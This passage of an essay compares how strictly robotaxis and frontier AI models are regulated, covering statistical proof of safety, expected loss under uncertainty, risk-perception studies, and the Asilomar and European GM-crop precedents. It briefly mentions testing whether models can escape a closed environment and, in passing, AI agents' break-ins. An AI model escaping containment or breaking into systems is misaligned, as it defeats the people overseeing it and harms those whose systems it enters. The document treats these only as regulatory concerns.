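A legislature that ignored lobbyists and had no bias against machines might still demand more of robotaxis than of human drivers, for several reasons.

One is that a regulator can set a numerical target for a fleet and check whether the company meets it. If the chance of a fatal crash is *p* per mile, the probability of driving *n* miles without one is

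(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the chance of a death is *p* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. At the American average of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was safer than average. Being able to check safety this way lets regulators set exact requirements, but it doesn't by itself justify making them harsh.

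Shared software is a better reason for harshness. Suppose 1,000 cars come to an unfamiliar road layout, and each driver, human or software, has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. With human drivers, about ten cars will go wrong. With identical software, there is a 99% chance that no car goes wrong and a 1% chance that all of them do. The average is ten either way, but after one human makes a mistake, the next driver still has only a 1% chance of making it, whereas after one software mistake, the next car will almost certainly repeat it. In the Wuhan outage, one fault stopped many cars in a single evening.

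Consent is a weaker reason. Pedestrians never agreed to share the street with robotaxis, but they never agreed to share it with drunk drivers either. The legal scholar George Fletcher proposed a more useful distinction in 1972. He thought it fair for drivers to impose roughly equal risks on one another, but thought that someone who imposes a risk without bearing a similar one owes compensation for the harm. A robotaxi company puts pedestrians at risk but faces no risk from them. However, a robotaxi often replaces a car that a human would have driven. If the robotaxi is safer, pedestrians face less danger than before, and it is hard to see why they should object.

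A company can also correct its product more thoroughly than a state can correct its drivers. An update can remove a fault from every car overnight, while a campaign against phone use at the wheel changes only some drivers' behavior. Regulators can reasonably demand more from whoever can fix the problem at the lowest cost.

### Whether these reasons also justify more blame

Strict rules are meant to prevent future harm, while blame concerns what someone has already done. A dangerous fault shared across a fleet is a reason to stop the fleet, but not to think worse of the car that revealed it. Participants in the blame experiments may have mixed up the two, since they could express worry about the next crash only through a rating scale.

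The ability to correct a fault is relevant to blame, as some of the judges who read about the dazzled taxi may have thought. The company also knows about a fault once it has appeared, which makes a second failure more blameworthy than the first, so Waymo's repeated trouble with school buses deserves harsher judgment. The blame asymmetry is partly reasonable when people direct the extra blame at the company.

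Some of the experimental results are much harder to justify. People blamed software less when a human was supposed to supervise it. But driver-assistance software, which a human supervises, runs in millions of cars, far more than any robotaxi fleet, so a shared fault in it could do more damage, and its maker can also send out updates. People who judged machines by the reasons above would not have blamed supervised software less, or judged a car less harshly because it was called "Alina".

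### Applying the same reasons to frontier models

Three of these four reasons apply to frontier models, at least two of them with greater force. Developers run many copies of one model, so a flaw can appear in all of them. If thieves copy the model or the developer releases it for download, an update can't reach every copy. Consent matters more because people can avoid streets with robotaxis but not an engineered pandemic. The pandemic risk also adds to existing dangers rather than replacing a larger one. A defender of the companies could answer that AI may also prevent disasters, for example by speeding up vaccine research, so its net effect on risk isn't obvious.

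Developers can correct their models by retraining them or filtering their outputs, but nobody knows how well this works against the worst failures. That uncertainty is a reasonable argument against a detailed technical rule, which might require the wrong remedy, but not against letting an official stop a release. That power is most useful when nobody can write the right rule in advance.

Only the argument from counting clearly favors looser rules for frontier models. Four years have passed without a frontier catastrophe since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* each year, the probability of four years without one is (1 − *p*)⁴, which is still 5% when *p* is 53%. By the standard used above for the robotaxi fleet, this record therefore can't rule out a yearly chance as high as 53%. Few people think the danger is nearly that large, but they must have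 reasons other than the four-year record.

A regulator can't test a target such as "one catastrophe per thousand years" by waiting to see what happens, but she can test for capabilities that affect the risk, such as whether a model can help with a biological weapon or escape a closed environment.

### Expected loss when the probability is unknown

Lawmakers often treat a danger that nobody can measure as if it were small. An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, and missing evidence about the probability doesn't make the expected loss small. The example below uses invented numbers to show why.

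Suppose robotaxis will kill 10 people next year. A frontier catastrophe would kill 10 million, and its chance of happening next year is either 1 in a million or 1 in 1,000. If the lower figure is right, the expected loss is 10 deaths, the same as for robotaxis. If the higher one is right, it is 10,000. A legislator who doesn't know which is right can weight each figure by how much she believes it:

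| Her confidence in the lower figure | Expected deaths next year |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10 |
| 99% | 110 |
| 90% | 1,009 |
| 50% | 5,005 |

Even if she is 99% sure of the lower figure, the expected loss is eleven times what it would be if she were certain, and nearly all of it comes from the small chance that the danger is high. Her ignorance therefore increases the expected loss, because she lacks evidence for the lower figure.

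An obvious reply is that the numbers are arbitrary, and anyone can reach any conclusion by inventing a large enough disaster. For example, the Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on climate change, assumed for its modeling that humanity had a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. A 2016 report on global catastrophes used this assumption to suggest that a typical person was more than five times as likely to die in an extinction as in a car crash. *The Atlantic* repeated the comparison, although nobody had ever estimated the 0.1%. An opponent of regulation could just as easily invent a 1-in-1,000 chance that strict rules will delay a cure that would have saved 10 million people.

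*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 80 specialists whose median estimate was a 6% chance of extinction this century from any cause, or roughly 1 in 1,200 a year. Expert opinion does not settle the matter, because people who think extinction is likely are probably more inclined to become specialists in it, and none of them has been able to check a forecast of this kind.

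Working backwards from the cost of a rule relies less on invented probabilities. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and society values a statistical life at $10 million. Saving ten million lives is then worth $100 trillion, so the rule pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. For the legislator who is 90% sure of the lower figure, the rule has to remove about a tenth of the risk. For the one who is 99% sure, it has to remove about nine-tenths, which would be hard for any rule to achieve. The example doesn't justify every expensive precaution.

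The objection that the numbers are arbitrary is a valid reason to doubt precise rankings of dangers, but it doesn't justify loose rules, because treating a danger's probability as negligible is also a guess. A legislator who won't rely on any guess needs another way to choose, such as starting with cheap measures that also produce evidence.

### Neglect of rare disasters

Legislators and voters may neglect frontier catastrophes because people are bad at thinking about rare disasters. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) attributes society's mismanagement of rare catastrophic risks to three causes. The first is what he calls the unavailability heuristic, since people have no examples of an unprecedented disaster to recall. The second is mass numbing, a weak response to very large numbers of victims. The third is underdeterrence. The threat of a lawsuit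 makes companies careful about ordinary accidents, but a company could never pay for a large enough catastrophe, and the courts might not survive it.

Jonathan Wiener argues that the best reason to act early is that societies can't learn from a mistake they don't survive. He considers scientific uncertainty alone, the usual argument for precaution, a weaker reason because societies can often begin cautiously and learn from their mistakes. He also warns that a careless precaution can increase another catastrophic risk. His account explains the difference between robotaxis and frontier models without any concern for particular victims, since robotaxi companies and their regulators learn from every crash.

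The account also implies that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, the opposite of the usual pattern for vivid dangers. Survey evidence only partly supports this. In the first American survey by Coleman and colleagues, the median participant gave extinction a 5% chance this century, close to the specialists' 6%. The median Chinese participant said 15%. The answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. In an earlier study, only about 3% of participants expected extinction within 100 years.

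The public also seems to care about the problem. When Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues from most to least important, preventing extinction had an average rank of 5.3. It came behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transportation and of reducing car crashes, which came last at 6.7. If lawmakers followed these priorities, they would be stricter about extinction than about ordinary road safety. But the participants ranked extinction and car crashes in general, not AI or robotaxis, so the survey doesn't measure demand for either set of rules.

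Yet most people did not make preventing extinction the top priority, and arguments did little to change their minds. In the first American survey, the median participant thought the chance of extinction would have to reach 30% before preventing it should come first. Coleman and colleagues then asked half of another 1,000 people to consider a threat to a city of one million before considering one to the whole world. This lowered the median threshold from 20% to 9.5%, but did not change how participants weighed extinction against health care or education.

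Another experiment taught half of its 568 participants to calculate expected losses, using examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption. The training took 10 to 15 minutes and most people passed the practice questions, but their priorities did not change. The training lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%. Advocates have little reason to hope that arithmetic like the example above will win over the public.

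### Numbness to large numbers

The psychologist Paul Slovic has studied why people react so weakly to mass death. In *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), an essay on genocide, he compares it to the way people perceive light. When a lamp becomes four times as bright, it may look only twice as bright. Perceived size often follows a power law:

*perceived size* = (*actual size*)^*β*, with *β* below 1

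If *β* were 0.5 for deaths, a million deaths would feel only a thousand times as bad as one. Slovic contrasts this with two defensible ways to value lives. One counts each life equally. The other gives very large losses more than proportional weight, because they threaten the survival of a whole society.

His main evidence comes from experiments that Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues published in 1997. In one, people decided how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 if the disease threatened 15,000 people, and 100,000 if it threatened 290,000. People seemed to be judging the share of lives saved, as they did in Jenni and Loewenstein's study of traffic deaths. Friedrich and colleagues found the same with cars. People who believed that braking accidents killed more people each year wanted antilock brakes to save more lives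 before they would make the brakes mandatory.

The evidence for numbness is mixed. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated two of the 1997 experiments with 4,799 people in Britain and the United States. Both attempts at one experiment reproduced the original result. All three attempts at the other produced the opposite result, a preference for saving a smaller share of the people at risk. The effect seems to depend on whether people compare the options side by side and on other details of the procedure, so it is a weak basis for explaining legislation.

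Even a reliable numbing effect would not predict loose rules for frontier AI, because under the power law a million deaths still feel far worse than one. Slovic recognizes this problem and argues that compassion can collapse as the number of victims grows, but much of his evidence comes from the charity experiments on single and grouped victims, which replicated poorly.

### How bad people think extinction would be

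People may also fail to see how much worse extinction is than a catastrophe that leaves some survivors. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three futures: one without a catastrophe, one in which nearly everyone dies, and one in which everyone dies. He thought the difference between the second and third was much greater than the difference between the first and second, because extinction also prevents all future generations from existing, but he expected most people to disagree.

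In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this by asking participants to rank three futures: one with no deaths, one in which a catastrophe killed 80% of humanity, and one in which it killed everyone. Those who ranked them in the expected order then said whether the step from no deaths to 80% or the step from 80% to 100% was worse. In the ordinary version of the question, a majority chose the first step, as Parfit had predicted.

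Other participants read altered versions, in which the victims were zebras, or the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them, or the text reminded readers that survivors could have a long future, or it promised the survivors a very long and happy one. These are the shares who thought the final step to extinction was worse:

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
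|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Infertility | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder of the long future | 50% | 39% | – |
| Very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect what happens afterwards. The zebra and infertility versions made people focus less on the immediate deaths, and more people then saw extinction as uniquely bad, although the infertility result just missed statistical significance in the American sample. A separate group of people who work to reduce extinction risks consistently thought extinction was uniquely bad.

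This explains why philosophers and the public disagree about extinction, but it explains little about regulation. Participants who did not think extinction uniquely bad were comparing it with the deaths of more than six billion people, which they presumably also wanted to prevent. Under SB 53's definition, a frontier AI catastrophe could be as small as 51 deaths or serious injuries, and people can want strict rules against that without caring about distant generations.

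### Dread works in the opposite direction

Another of Slovic's findings predicts the opposite of numbness. *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes surveys in which people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new or controllable they were. Two scales accounted for most of the differences. One, which he called dread, combined a lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. The other measured how unknown a hazard was. Nuclear power scored high on both. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted the government to regulate it strictly, while experts' ratings of risk mostly followed the number of deaths in an average year.

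A frontier catastrophe would presumably score near the top of both scales. A robotaxi crash is unfamiliar, but it can't kill thousands of people at once. Dread should therefore lead the public to demand stricter rules for frontier models than for robotaxis, whereas numbness should lead it to demand weaker ones. Choosing whichever fits the outcome after the fact doesn't explain it. To test which is right, researchers would have to ask the same people how much they dread each danger, how many deaths they imagine, and which specific rules they would support.

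Slovic also argued that an accident can matter as a signal. A small accident in an unfamiliar system can convince the public that worse is coming, while a train wreck that kills many people may not change anyone's view of trains. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it led to expensive new requirements for the whole industry. Slovic's argument fits California's freeway order against Waymo better than any explanation based on victims. It would also explain why officials on two continents reacted to the AI agents' break-ins.

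### Recombinant DNA, a strict precedent without victims

In the 1970s, biologists restricted recombinant DNA, one of their most promising technologies, before it had hurt anyone. The technique combines genes from different species. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to work with genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. A colleague, Robert Pollack, warned him that the combined DNA might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he postponed the experiment.

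In July 1974 Berg and other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), one was giving bacteria a type of resistance gene that their species did not already have. The other was linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that can carry genes between bacteria. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts that many scientists protested, but all of them observed the halt.

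About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume recombinant DNA research under strict controls. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines matched each type of experiment to a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. For some experiments, researchers also had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Nobody knew how likely an accident was or how much harm it would do, but researchers could measure whether the bacteria survived.

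According to *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms*, the conference answered the complaint about arbitrary numbers by proposing to match containment to the estimated risk, and accepted that the estimates would be intuitive at first and improve with knowledge. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal, and NIH could relax the rules because the guidelines provided for amendments. The halt lasted only about six months, and Berg later thought that the early caution had helped the technology succeed, though the episode can also be read as a warning against precaution because the feared harm never came.

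These rules came early and demanded a lot, but the penalties were less strict. NIH could withdraw a laboratory's funding, but it had no general power to ban the experiments. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991), who ran NIH at the time, describes years of angry hearings, draft laws and attempts to stop the research through the courts. Congress never passed a law on the research, though Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted its own ordinance in 1977.

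The biologists did have related victims in mind. Fredrickson mentions NIH laboratories that commemorated scientists who had died of infections caught at work. Researchers had also discovered in the early 1960s that SV40 had contaminated some polio vaccine. Neither harm came from recombinant DNA, but both made an accident easier to imagine, as did novels such as *The Andromeda Strain*. Strict rules may need a plausible story about harm even if they don't need a victim of the technology itself.

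This success would be difficult to repeat with frontier models. Most of the scientists knew one another, worked in universities and relied on the same source of money. Frontier developers are rival companies with private investors, so no grant committee can make them stop.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European rules on genetically modified crops were legally binding on companies. A 1990 directive required official consent before anyone released a genetically modified organism into the environment or put one on the market. The first genetically modified tomato went on sale four years later, in the United States. From 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new modified crops, although nobody had shown that an approved crop had made anyone ill.

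Europe also had other motives for restricting genetically modified crops. In 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with mad cow disease, and many Europeans stopped trusting officials who told them that food was safe. The victims of that disease may therefore have led to stricter rules on genetically modified crops, though they can't explain the original directive of 1990. Blocking American crops also protected European farmers. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that Europe's delays in approving the crops had broken trade rules.

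American officials had much the same science and let farmers plant the crops widely from 1996. A general theory of how people think about victims can't explain why two rich societies chose opposite rules for the same crops. The OECD slides list modified crops, climate change and toxic chemicals as subjects on which Europe has been stricter since the 1990s, but they also list smoking and fine-particle air pollution as subjects on which the United States has been stricter.

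In both precedents, biologists needed grants and seed companies needed consent to sell, so officials could refuse these before any harm had occurred. A frontier AI developer in California needs neither a grant nor consent to sell.
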